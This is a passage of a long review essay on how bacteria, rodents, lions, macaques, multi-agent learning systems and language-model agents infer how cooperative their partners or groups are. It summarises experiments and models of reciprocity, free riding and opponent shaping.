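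Allen, McNally and colleagues (2016), in *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats*, argue that this lets a cell match its enzyme output to the share of cooperators around it. The process has four steps:

1. Normal cells release a little signal all the time.
2. When the signal binds to a receptor inside a normal cell, the cell makes more enzyme and also more signal.
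3. Mutants without a working receptor make very little of either, whatever surrounds them. They still benefit from other cells' enzyme, so they are free riders.
4. If most cells are normal, they stimulate each other and the signal builds up. If most are mutants, the signal stays weak and the few normal cells make little enzyme.

To test this, Allen and colleagues mixed normal cells and mutants in different proportions. They started every culture at the same density and shook it so that the two types stayed mixed, then measured the signal and the enzyme after six hours. If each normal cell made a fixed amount of enzyme, the total would be proportional to x, the share of normal cells. Instead, the best fit was:

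total enzyme ∝ x^2.49

enzyme per normal cell ∝ x^1.49

| Normal cells in the culture | Enzyme per normal cell | Total enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 72% | 57% |
| 50% | 36% | 18% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% |

The exponent for total enzyme could be from about 1.5 to 3.5, but it is clearly above 1. The concentrations of the two main signal molecules rose with exponents of 2.6 and 3.8.

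When Allen and colleagues added extra signal to mixed cultures, the normal cells made enzyme at a high, constant rate whatever the mix. The cells therefore respond to the signal itself, not to how well fed they are. Making more enzyme when better fed could also have produced the pattern described above, and would be a bacterial version of payoff-based learning. Because the cells respond to the signal, an experimenter can make them cooperate with free riders by adding more.

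### When matching the group pays

Allen and colleagues also worked out when this kind of regulation would help cooperators spread. In their model, n cells picked at random start each colony, and a share p of the whole population are cooperators. A cell that cooperates fully gives up an amount c and produces a benefit b, which the colony shares equally. The marginal per capita return is therefore b / (nc).

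Suppose first that cooperators always make the full amount. Since the colonies form at random, a cooperator has no better companions than a free rider does, so cooperating pays only if the cell's own share of the benefit exceeds its cost:

b / (nc) > 1

At that point there is no dilemma. Now suppose that each cooperator's output is proportional to the share of cooperators in its colony, G. It pays cG, and every cell in the colony receives bG², because a colony with more cooperators also gets more from each of them. The condition becomes:

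b / (nc) > (1 + (n − 1)p) / (1 + 2(n − 1)p)

For colonies of ten in which half of all cells are cooperators, the required return (the right-hand side) is 5.5 / 10, or 0.55. Cooperators can therefore spread even though each gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. If only 1 percent of cells are cooperators, the required return is 0.92, so regulation does little to help cooperation get started. In large colonies with plenty of cooperators, the required return approaches 0.5, or about 0.4 with the steeper response that Allen and colleagues measured.

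The two strains also competed for 40 hours. Both grew faster with more normal cells, and the mutants gained their biggest advantage where normal cells were common. According to a model fitted to these results, normal cells that always made the full amount would have lost to the mutants in every mix. Such cells would survive only in colonies started by a single cell, whereas cells that adjust their production could coexist with mutants even in a fully mixed population.

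This protection depends on an honest signal. A mutant that released a lot of signal but made little enzyme would cause the normal cells to make too much enzyme. Allen and colleagues don't show that the normal cells could resist such a mutant, though they note that the mutants found in patients usually make little of either. In *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication*, Czárán, Scheuring and colleagues (2024) simulated bacteria whose signal is an unavoidable by-product of cooperating, and found that faking the signal almost never benefited the bacteria that did it. Some real bacteria use nisin, a toxin they make against competitors, as this kind of signal.

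### Density, kinship or cooperativeness?

Quorum sensing is usually explained as a way for cells to measure how crowded they are. In *Microbial Communication, Cooperation and Cheating*, Czárán and Hoekstra (2009) explain that many public goods are worth making only if enough cells make them together, so a cell saves resources by waiting until there are enough. They point out that signal molecules also become more concentrated when they drift away slowly, which is hard to distinguish from crowding.

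Crowding can't explain the results of the mixing experiment, because the cultures started at the same density and the small remaining differences in density explained none of the variation. But the experiment doesn't show what usually changes the signal outside the laboratory. Allen and colleagues found that mutants made up from 0 to 100 percent of the bacteria in patients' samples, and suggest that the mix of cells may matter at least as much as their density. They don't think this rules out the other functions.

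The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. In Czárán and Hoekstra's simulation, bacteria fill every square of a grid, so the total density never changes. A cell that can respond starts cooperating when enough cells in its three-by-three neighbourhood release the signal, so it responds to the number of potential cooperators nearby, not the total number of cells. Czárán and colleagues found that such sensing is most useful when the average number of cooperators is close to the number needed and varies a lot from place to place. The information is most likely to change what a cell should do under those conditions.

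Schluter, Schoech and colleagues (2016) propose in *The Evolution of Quorum Sensing as a Mechanism to Infer Kinship* that a cell can use the quorum-sensing signal to detect when it is among relatives. They simulated dense colonies on a surface, where a dividing cell gradually surrounds itself with its own descendants. Cells that always released a public good did badly when free riders outnumbered them four to one, because the free riders grew faster and smothered them. Cells that waited for the signal to build up before releasing the good did better, because by then most of their neighbours were clones that would also cooperate.

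To separate kinship from density, Schluter and colleagues kept the number of cells the same and changed only their starting positions. When the cells were sorted by type, cells that began cooperating almost at once beat the free riders. When the cells were placed at random, only those that waited for a strong signal won. But in another simulation, they used a built-in time delay to show that the advantage came from when the cells started cooperating, so a cell that simply waited might do well without sensing anything about its neighbours.

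Kinship and cooperativeness are nearly the same thing if only a cell's clones cooperate with it. The two differed in Allen and colleagues' cultures, where the mutants were genetically almost identical to the normal cells but lacked the receptor. The normal cells made less enzyme among the mutants even though they were very close relatives, so they were responding to the share of cells that cooperate, unless kinship means sharing the receptor gene.

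A bacterial cell takes up a chemical that comes from all its neighbours at once, so neither recognition of individuals nor conditioning can explain its behaviour. The closest equivalent to arousal would be a signal that gets stronger for an unrelated reason, such as crowding or still water. A cell can't use the concentration of a single signal to tell these causes apart, although Czárán and colleagues mention some evidence that bacteria with two signals can distinguish crowding from slow diffusion.

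### Rats that have received help

In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky tested whether receiving help makes a rat more helpful to others. They trained female rats to pull a stick that moved a tray within reach of a neighbouring rat. The neighbour got an oat flake, and the rat that pulled the stick got nothing.

Nineteen rats each went through two treatments in random order. In one, three unfamiliar rats took turns as the neighbour over five days, and the neighbour pulled eight times each day. In the other, three different neighbours never pulled, and the rat received its eight flakes after the neighbour had left. On the sixth day, the rat could pull for a rat that had not been one of these neighbours and was the same individual after both treatments.

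Rats pulled 21 percent more often after receiving help than after receiving none (0.86 versus 0.71 times a minute), or about six pulls instead of five in a seven-minute test. Rats that had received help also pulled sooner once a flake was on the tray, typically after 6 seconds rather than 24.

Individual recognition can't explain the difference, since the rats' partner in the final test had never helped them. Rutte and Taborsky also argue against conditioning. The rats did not pull during the first five days, so they could not have learned that pulling was rewarded, and they received the same amount of food in both treatments. When alone in the cage, they pulled only 0.29 times a minute after either treatment.

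But the rats got their food at different times. Those that received help ate while another rat was next door, and the others ate after it had gone. The helped rats might therefore have learned to associate a neighbour with food and become more active around the tray when a neighbour was present. Testing the rats alone wouldn't reveal this.

Arousal is even harder to rule out. Rutte and Taborsky suggest that fairly simple hormonal or neural changes might produce the effect. They also cite an experiment in which people who found a coin in a public telephone were more likely to help a stranger pick up dropped papers. Nobody had helped these people, so finding the coin gave them no information about how cooperative others were. If a good mood is enough to make people help, the same may be true of rats.

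### How one experience can track a group

A mood could still make an animal's helpfulness follow how cooperative its group is, as the memory of the last encounter does in models of generalised reciprocity. Suppose that half of all groups are cooperative, with 80 percent of members helping, and that in the other half only 20 percent help. An animal that receives help from a random groupmate is in a cooperative group with a probability of 0.8. The chance that the next groupmate will help is then:

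0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

After a refusal, the chance is 32 percent. So an animal that helps more after receiving help will, on average, help more in cooperative groups, even if it has no concept of a group. This happens only because some groups are more cooperative than others.

The rats' three neighbours came from different cages and did not form a group, and in each treatment either all of them helped or none did. The experiment therefore shows that rats respond to recent help, but not that their response depends on how cooperative a group is. Researchers could test that by varying how many of a rat's companions pull and checking whether the rat helps more when more of them do.

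### Mice that have received grooming

Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, report a similar effect in male mice. They stressed a mouse by restraining it for half an hour, then put it back with a cage-mate for an hour. Some pairs could touch, and the cage-mate often groomed the stressed mouse. A wire mesh separated the other pairs. Later, the researchers restrained a different cage-mate and watched how the originally restrained mouse treated it. The 24 mice that had been able to touch their partner groomed this stressed cage-mate for longer than the 20 that had been separated by mesh.

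Mice in the first group were not more sociable or active in general. They groomed unstressed cage-mates no more than the other mice did, and they didn't sniff or huddle more. The groups did not differ in tests of anxiety a day after the first meeting, although with only eight mice in each group, the tests could have missed a small difference. Practice doesn't seem to explain the result, because mice that had groomed a stressed partner did not groom another stressed partner more afterwards.

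In a separate experiment, mice groomed the original helper about as much as mice in the first experiment had groomed a different cage-mate, so the effect didn't seem to depend on recognising who had helped. Male mice also groomed the original helper more if it had groomed them more. This correlation comes from 13 mice, and it might arise because mice that get on well groom each other a lot on both occasions.

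The researchers then gave some mice a drug that dulls touch before the first meeting. These mice received about as much grooming as mice without the drug and could still see and smell their partner, but they later groomed others less. The feel of grooming seems to matter. A mouse judging how helpful its cage-mates were might also have used sight and smell, but it may not have noticed the grooming if it could barely feel it.

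The mesh prevented all contact, not just help, so the main comparison can't separate the effect of help from the effect of other contact. The mice had also lived together for at least four weeks. If they were averaging everything they knew about their cage-mates, one more hour should have made little difference, unless they had rarely seen each other under stress. Sun and colleagues found no effect in females, which received much less grooming than males. They also acknowledge that the people scoring the behaviour knew which group each mouse was in.

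### Rats that distinguish between partners

Rats can also remember who helped them. In a follow-up experiment, Rutte and Taborsky found that a rat was 50.7 percent more likely to help a partner that had helped it than to help a stranger after other rats had helped it. The researchers suggest that rats use what they know about a partner if they know anything about it, and otherwise rely on their recent experience with rats in general.

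This may apply only to females. Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2023), in *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats*, report that in earlier experiments male rats returned help to rats that had helped them but did not become more helpful to others, so male rats apparently don't apply what they have learned about individuals to strangers. Among the mice, the males were the ones that became more helpful to others, so no simple rule about sex holds for both species and both kinds of help.

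Enghelhardt and colleagues also tested whether the quality of help matters. Each of 20 rats received food from two partners, one giving small pieces of cheese and the other larger pieces of carrot. The carrot pieces contained more calories, but the rats preferred cheese. When the partners were unfamiliar, the rats later gave more food to the one that had given them cheese.

The rats treated partners that gave cheese differently from partners that gave carrot, even though both pulled about equally often. This is a problem for the idea that rats judge how cooperative a partner is, because the partners were equally helpful and differed in how much the rat liked the food they gave. The rats must have been able to tell the two partners apart, but they may only have associated one partner's smell with cheese.

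The rats also pulled about 40 percent less for partners they already knew. All of these partners had been uncooperative in another experiment six to nine weeks earlier. The rats may have remembered this, or they may have been less interested in familiar partners.

### Lionesses that notice laggards and advance anyway

Lionesses defend a shared territory against other prides. A lioness that hangs back during an encounter keeps the benefits of the territory while her companions risk injury. *Modes of Cooperation During Territorial Defense by African Lions* (Grinnell, 2002) describes a study in which Heinsohn and Packer played recordings of unfamiliar females' roars through a loudspeaker hidden 200 metres from the lionesses. Over two years and 6 to 15 recordings with the same eight prides, some females consistently led the approach to the loudspeaker and others consistently lagged behind.

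Heinsohn and Packer then compared how six leaders behaved with another leader and with a laggard. The averages were:

| | With another leader | With a laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's time to cover the first 100 metres | 110 seconds | 192 seconds |
| How far behind the companion was | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Leader's glances back | 1.0 | 4.3 |

All six leaders were slower, got further ahead and looked back more when they were with a laggard. Grinnell takes this as a sign that the leaders recognised certain companions as unreliable and remembered their past behaviour.

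The slower approach gave leaders more time to look back, but this explains only part of the difference, because they also glanced back more often per minute, about 1.4 times with a laggard and 0.5 times with another leader. A more serious difficulty for the memory explanation is that the laggard was already falling behind. A lioness who finds herself alone in front of intruders may become more cautious whatever she remembers about her companion. To separate memory from this reaction, researchers would have to check whether leaders slow down or look back before the laggard drops behind. A leader may also have learned through conditioning in earlier encounters that approaching with that companion is dangerous, which would be hard to distinguish in practice from remembering that she is unreliable.

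The leaders kept advancing without the laggard, which a strict rule of reciprocity would have ruled out, and were 48 to 106 seconds ahead at the halfway point. An observer who recorded only whether each lioness advanced would have concluded that the leaders hadn't noticed the difference or didn't care. A member of a group can therefore know that others are uncooperative and respond with caution, without punishing them or ceasing to contribute.

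Grinnell suggests that leaders gain enough from keeping the territory to tolerate some laggards, which are also close relatives. As in a volunteer's dilemma, only some of the lionesses need to defend it. Laggards may also be more useful than they look. Of the 12 laggards that Heinsohn and Packer studied, three lagged least when their help was most needed, three lagged most at those times, and six behaved the same whatever the odds.

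The paired tests concern one companion's reliability, not how cooperative a group is. Lionesses do respond to group size. They consistently approached only when they outnumbered the intruders, and they watched their companions more closely when three intruders roared instead of one. To find out whether they also judge how reliable the group is, researchers could keep the number of companions the same and vary how many are laggards.

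Male lions pay less attention to each other's behaviour. *Cooperation in male lions* (Grinnell, Packer and Pusey, 1995) found that males living with a pride always approached the roars of strange males when they had company. They failed to approach only in three of the eight tests in which a lone male heard three intruders. Kinship and the companions' behaviour made no difference, although some males consistently lagged behind.

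Grinnell's explanation is that males usually hold a pride for only two or three years and may never get another, so they have too much to lose by holding back. A male that will advance anyway gains little from knowing how reliable his companions are. Lionesses have less at stake in each encounter and can hold back, so the same information is more useful to them.

### Macaques that may know what the group thinks of them

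Pigtailed macaques seem to respond to their group's agreement about who is powerful, which no single companion could tell them. *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems* (Flack, 2012) defines a macaque's power as the degree to which the group agrees that it can use force successfully in a fight. This agreement builds up from interactions between pairs. A macaque that has lost to another often enough starts silently baring its teeth at the other in peaceful situations. According to Flack and de Waal (2007), signals that only ever go in one direction can communicate a lasting pattern of subordination, not just submission in one encounter.

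The direction of the signals changes much less often than the outcome of the fights. In a captive group with 48 mature animals, 761 pairs fought during the study, and the outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times. Among the 704 pairs that exchanged the peaceful signal, its direction reversed twice in four months. Flack concludes that one signal predicts who will win better than the result of any single fight does.

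A simple measure of an animal's power is:

power = signals received × number of different senders

A macaque's power score depends on how many signals it receives and how many groupmates send them. A macaque that receives 12 signals from one groupmate scores 12, while one that receives two signals from each of six groupmates scores 72. The measure in *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* also takes into account how evenly the signals are spread among the senders. Power is a group-level regularity in the sense used earlier, because an animal's score stays the same if two of the senders swap behaviours.

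*A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State* reports that macaques appear to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and how many animals send them, and may use this to decide what they can safely do. *Control of finite critical behaviour* describes a group in which the four most powerful animals did most of the effective policing (intervening impartially in other animals' fights). Policing is risky for a macaque that others are willing to attack, but much less risky for one that nearly all the others submit to.

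The macaques might manage this without estimating any consensus. An animal that recognises each groupmate could treat each one according to the signals it has received from them. It could also learn from experience, and keep intervening in fights if it has done so before without getting hurt. Or frequent signals might make it bolder, much as recent help may make a rat more helpful. These possibilities are hard to separate using Flack's evidence, which comes from watching animals whose power was closely tied to their history of fighting. Flack also says it is still an open question how macaques would make such estimates.

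Even if macaques do perceive their own power, they are judging how the group regards one animal, not how willing its members are to help each other. But the same kind of calculation could help an animal judge how cooperative its group is. One act of help from each of ten groupmates is much better evidence of a cooperative group than ten acts from one groupmate, who may just be a friend. An animal that remembers only its last experience can't tell these cases apart. Experimenters could give rats the same amount of help from either one partner or several, and see whether help from several makes them more generous to a stranger.

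## Learning agents built to infer what their teammates are like

Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the 2019 paper on the volunteer's dilemma, thought its model might also be useful for building machines. In the University of Washington's announcement, Rao suggested that a machine might behave in ways "better aligned with the values of humans" if it simulated the "mind of a group" and how its own actions affect that group.

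Engineers were already building agents that infer what their teammates are like, mostly to make the agents more effective rather than better aligned. These agents are easier to study than people or rats because a researcher can switch off an agent's model of its teammates, or change what it values, and then run the agent again.

### Working with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that works well with teammates it has never trained with, such as warehouse robots from another manufacturer. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three standard assumptions: the agents have not agreed on a plan beforehand, the designer does not control the teammates, and the teammates are collaborative. The last assumption means the agent usually has to work out how its teammates operate, not whether they are willing to help.

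Most of these agents repeat the same loop:

1. Observe what the teammates do.
2. Infer a type for each teammate, such as "goes for the nearest food", or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network learns to use as a summary of behaviour.
3. Predict what the teammates will do next.
4. Choose the action that should work best given that prediction.

Suppose a teammate in a foraging game is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type moves towards the nearest food 90 percent of the time, and the second does so 30 percent of the time. If the teammate moves towards the nearest food three times in a row, the odds are 0.9³ to 0.3³, or 27 to 1, that it is the first type. The agent can then leave that food to its teammate and look for other food.

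The 2017 survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* traces the idea back to "fictitious play", a 1951 method in which each player expects the other to choose each action as often as it has so far. It also describes a shortcut for the last two steps, in which the agent identifies a teammate's type and uses a response prepared in advance for that type. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), the dominant approach now is to train an agent with a varied population of teammates, so that it has experience with many ways of working before it is paired with a stranger.

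### One model per teammate or one for the group

An agent can keep a separate model of each teammate or a single summary of the group. Using separate models quickly takes too much computation if the agent has to consider every combination of their actions. If each of 1,000 teammates can take one of three actions, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 478 digits. A summary that records only how many teammates take each action has just 501,501 possible values.

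*Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2015) used counts of this kind to plan police actions at a protest. The police need to know how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters are heading for a site, but not which ones. Similar earlier methods could handle about four other agents, while this one planned for more than 1,000 protesters in about six hours.

The police agent still kept a separate belief about each protester, and it treated those beliefs as independent given the state of the protests. So learning that one protester was disruptive would not directly make it think others were more likely to be disruptive. An agent with one estimate for the whole group would automatically make that inference, which is useful if group members tend to be alike and misleading if they don't.

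*Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) presented an agent that modelled a few neighbours in detail and extrapolated from them to everyone else, in systems of up to 50 agents that could come and go. This method can misjudge the group if those neighbours are not typical of it.

The advantage of a group summary is that it requires only totals, whereas separate models of each teammate require the agent to see who did what. The summary doesn't necessarily need fewer observations. Suppose an agent watches nine teammates for ten rounds, and each contributes about half the time. Its estimate of any one teammate's contribution rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and its estimate of the group's rate by about 5. But it could get the same group estimate by averaging its estimates for the nine teammates.

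The price is that a summary hides differences between members. Cont and Hu (2025), in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*, worked out how much this can matter when a planner divides players into subgroups and treats everyone in a subgroup as alike. They measured the damage by how much players could gain on average by switching to a better strategy, and found that two errors limit it:

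- The planner treats each subgroup as if it were very large, which matters less as subgroups grow.
- Members of a subgroup differ from each other, which matters less if the subgroups are smaller and more uniform.

A planner therefore has to trade one error against the other. In the volunteer's dilemma, a planner could represent a mixed group with two summaries, one for steady contributors and one for free riders, where Khalvati and colleagues' single average could not. But Cont and Hu assume that the planner already knows how the players differ, and an agent that sees only totals would have to guess this.

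### A team whose members come and go

Some of the best-known methods from before 2025 kept a model of each teammate but shared the machinery between them. Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, designed one for teams whose membership changes during a task. Their method, Graph-based Policy Learning, has three parts:

- A neural network with a memory gives each teammate an embedding based on what it has done so far. When a teammate leaves, the agent deletes its embedding, and when one arrives, the agent starts a new one.
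- A second network predicts each teammate's next action from the embeddings.
- A third estimates how good each combination of everyone's actions would be for the agent.

The agent then averages over what its teammates might do:

value of an action = sum over the teammates' possible actions of (their probability × the value of the combination)

The number of combinations grows exponentially with team size, but the third network only adds up one term for each agent and one for each pair, so its computation grows with the square of team size.

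Rahman and colleagues trained agents on three games. In the first, agents collect objects that may take several agents to lift. In the second, at least two hunters have to corner a prey. In the third, two sides battle over a fort. Teams had at most three agents in training and five in testing, except in the fort game, which had at most six agents in training and ten in testing, counting both sides.

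| Average score in the larger teams | Foraging | Hunting | Fort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (better of two versions) | 2.40 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| Predicts teammates, but doesn't value combinations | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Neither | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Taken from a team that trained together | 0.91 | 19.2 | −4.8 |

The agents in the middle two rows also used a network that can handle any number of teammates. Adding predictions about teammates to this network helped a lot in hunting, little if at all in the fort game, and not in foraging. So predicting teammates doesn't reliably help unless the agent can also work out how their actions affect its own reward.

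Rahman and colleagues also tested versions for agents that can't see everything. The version that earned the most reward represented the overall situation and the teammates' actions more accurately than the version that was best at keeping track of unseen teammates. Knowing who was on the team was therefore less useful than knowing what they were doing.

### Several agents meeting several strangers

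A company's cars or robots may have to work with another company's, so a designer may control several members of a team but not all of them. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a small game to show why copying one good agent isn't enough. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and they win if exactly one chooses 1. The agents the designer doesn't control choose 1 with probability one third.

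If the designer controls one agent, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that agent does. If the designer controls two and gives both the same rule for choosing at random, their best chance of winning is still 4/9. But if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Agents that train together can learn to take different roles like this.

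Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, gives each controlled agent a single embedding that represents the whole team. An encoder network computes this embedding from what the agent itself has seen and done. During training, two other networks are trained to reconstruct every teammate's observations and actions from the embedding, so the encoder learns to include information about the teammates. The agent chooses its actions using the embedding and what it currently sees.

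This is closer to a summary of the group than a separate embedding for each teammate would be, but it is not an average, because it has to help predict what each member does. The predictions improved during an episode as the agent saw more of its teammates, so the agent was learning about that particular team.

On a pursuit task and four battles from the video game StarCraft II, POAM finished with better results than the same method without the embedding on three of the five tasks. On the other two, it learned faster but its final results were about the same. With teammates that weren't used in training either method, POAM did clearly better on the same three tasks. The embedding contains only information the agent had already observed, so it isn't surprising that an agent without one could sometimes catch up.

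### When a model of teammates helps

Newer tests suggest that explicit models of teammates help in fewer situations than their designers had hoped. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared existing methods, giving each the same amount of training. It scored agents as a share of the best known result with the same teammate, because a low raw score could just mean that the teammate was weak.

No method was best on every task. Agents with an explicit model of their teammates did about as well as those without one at foraging, and much worse in a small version of Hanabi, a card game where players give each other hints. The more elaborate of the two modelling methods did much better in Overcooked, a cooking game where partners need to take complementary jobs. *JaxAHT* suggests that the best response varies more from partner to partner in games like Overcooked, and that in other games, training an agent to predict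 its partner can interfere with training it to earn rewards.

Agents can also learn to model their partners without a special component for it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents with memory on Overcooked, alongside partners of varying competence. With new partners, the agents with memory made 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

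These experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent can tell how cooperative its team is. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out that teammates in this field have mostly differed only in their style of play. A teammate that leaves the onions to someone else is therefore usually following a different plan rather than free riding.

### Knowing that a partner is cooperative

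In a social dilemma, an agent may have a reason not to cooperate even when it knows exactly what its partner is like. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates knowing what a partner is like from caring about the partner, using a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

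The agents use active inference, a framework in which an agent chooses actions by minimising a quantity known as expected free energy. Here that mostly means weighing up points:

value of an action = (1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points

An agent with λ = 0 cares only about itself. Some agents also kept many guesses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and caring their partner was, and gave more weight to the guesses that best predicted the partner's choices. These agents learned to tell a cooperative partner from an uncooperative one.

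Pairs of selfish agents never reached mutual cooperation, whether or not they learned about each other. Pairs with λ = 0.6 that learned about each other cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. With a caring partner (λ = 0.7), learning increased mutual cooperation by at most about 6 percentage points, from 47 to 53 percent when the agent's own λ was 0.4.

The effect of learning may be larger than that. When both agents had a λ of 0.3, mutual cooperation was 1.5 percent without learning and 19.5 percent with it. The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. When agents with λ = 0.2 played a partner with λ = 0.7 and neither learned, mutual cooperation was about 2 percent in one analysis and 49 percent in another. But none of this affects the result for selfish agents.

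That result follows almost directly from the design. The agents in this comparison looked only one round ahead, and in a single round defecting pays more whatever the partner does. If q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the formula above favours cooperation only if:

λ > (1 + q) / 5

A selfish agent therefore defects at any q, so a better estimate of q can't make it cooperate. An agent needs a higher λ to cooperate when it is sure its partner will cooperate (0.4) than when it is sure its partner will defect (0.2), which is the opposite of how a conditional cooperator behaves.

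Looking further ahead can make knowledge of the partner much more useful. Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47 percent of rounds when they looked one round ahead and in 95 percent when they looked two rounds ahead, because the second round let them predict that the partner would return their cooperation. A selfish agent might also cooperate if it can influence what the partner does later, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent has to care about its partner to cooperate.

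### Cooperation between selfish agents that infer who they face

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found this kind of cooperation in agents that maximise only their own reward. They also used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could use the whole history of the current game but was not told whom it was playing. Half of its training games were against another learning agent, and the rest were against a simple program that had a randomly chosen probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round.

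The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages:

- An agent that trained only against the simple programs learned to work out which kind it was facing and to adjust within a single game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes while its network stays the same.
- A second agent, training against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. It made cooperating the first agent's best option while keeping the larger share of the points for itself.
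- When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

Cooperation collapsed if the agents knew from the start of each game whom they were facing, even though they had better information about their opponents than the agents that cooperated. Weis and colleagues think this happened because an agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to learn during the game, so the opponent can't influence it by changing what it learns. Agents that trained only against another learner, not against the simple programs, also ended up defecting.

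An agent's ability to infer what its partner is like therefore made it exploitable, and cooperation emerged because both partners could be exploited in this way. If an agent always defected regardless of what its partner did, the partner would have no way to influence it.

### From pairs to groups

Both experiments used pairs. Mutual extortion may be much weaker in a public goods game, where withholding also hurts contributors and the others might not be able to tell who withheld. Weis and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

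Some methods for influencing other learners do extend to groups, at least on paper. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one, Advantage Alignment, as working with more than two agents. An action's "advantage" is how much better it is for an agent than its average action would be. The method trains an agent as if the advantage of its action were:

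own advantage now + weight × (own past advantages, added up) × (the others' advantages now, added up)

If things have gone well for the agent, it learns to favour actions that help the others, and if they have gone badly, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. The formula adds up the others' advantages regardless of which of them helped the agent. This makes it closer to generalised reciprocity than to tit-for-tat, and an agent could treat a whole group well or badly because of what one member did.

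*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) trained agents that spread reputations through a network, and found less cooperation among 30 or 60 agents than among 10. One possible reason is that reputations had to pass through more agents to spread, since the average distance between two agents grew to about 2.5 steps with 30 agents and 3 with 60. But all three groups had the same amount of training, and the larger ones might have reached the same level of cooperation with more training.

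The evidence on larger teams is stronger when everyone wants the same outcome. Rahman and colleagues' agents coped with more teammates than they had trained with, but they didn't have to decide whether the others deserved their help.

### What the agent uses its estimate for

Agents with the same accurate estimate of a group can make opposite choices if they value different things. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Parma volunteer's dilemma with a threshold of two, and estimates that each of the other four players contributes with probability θ. If p is the probability that the agent's contribution is decisive, contributing changes its own expected earnings by 2p − 1, as in Khalvati and colleagues' model. A decisive contribution also earns 2 units for each of the other four players, so contributing changes the group's expected total by 10p − 1.

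| Estimate of θ | Chance of being decisive | Change in own earnings | Change in group's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | −0.18 | +3.1 |
| 0.6 | 15% | −0.69 | +0.54 |
| 0.8 | 3% | −0.95 | −0.74 |

A selfish agent keeps its unit in all three cases. An agent that values everyone's earnings equally contributes in the first two but keeps its unit in the third, the most cooperative group, so an observer couldn't tell the two agents apart there.

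Rao's suggestion therefore depends on the machine's objective as well as its model of the group. A selfish machine that could simulate the "mind of a group" over many rounds might use the simulation to find out how rarely it can contribute before the others stop contributing.

A machine with a fixed concern for others can be exploited. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent whose concern for others was set at λ = 0.6 with a selfish one, the first agent cooperated throughout and earned about 5 points a round less than its partner. Learning about its partner didn't protect it, because it couldn't change λ in response.

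One solution is to make how much an agent cares about each player depend on what it infers about that player. The Bayesian Reciprocator does this by keeping a separate belief about each one. An agent that could only estimate how cooperative the group was as a whole would have to become less generous to everyone when it noticed free riding, as the players in Stewart and Raihani's model do.

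## Tests of language-model agents in groups, with and without people

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps, often alongside other agents. Unlike an agent that learns a game from scratch, it has already been trained on a lot of writing about cooperation and trained to be helpful. It may therefore contribute by default, whatever the rest of its group does. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that some agents in public goods games kept giving the same amount, such as 10 tokens, because they followed a rigid rule.

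### Fair shares at any risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a game with a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, then see what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability p, which they know from the start.

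If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units, or 2 a round, and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half, and by contributing exactly the target when p is above one half.

Each model played ten games with five copies of itself at each level of risk. Every model except Grok gave about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero, although this left them with fewer units and protected nobody.

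| Model | Given at zero risk | Given at zero risk when told that only its own payoff matters | Games that reached the target, all risks | Average expected payoff, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

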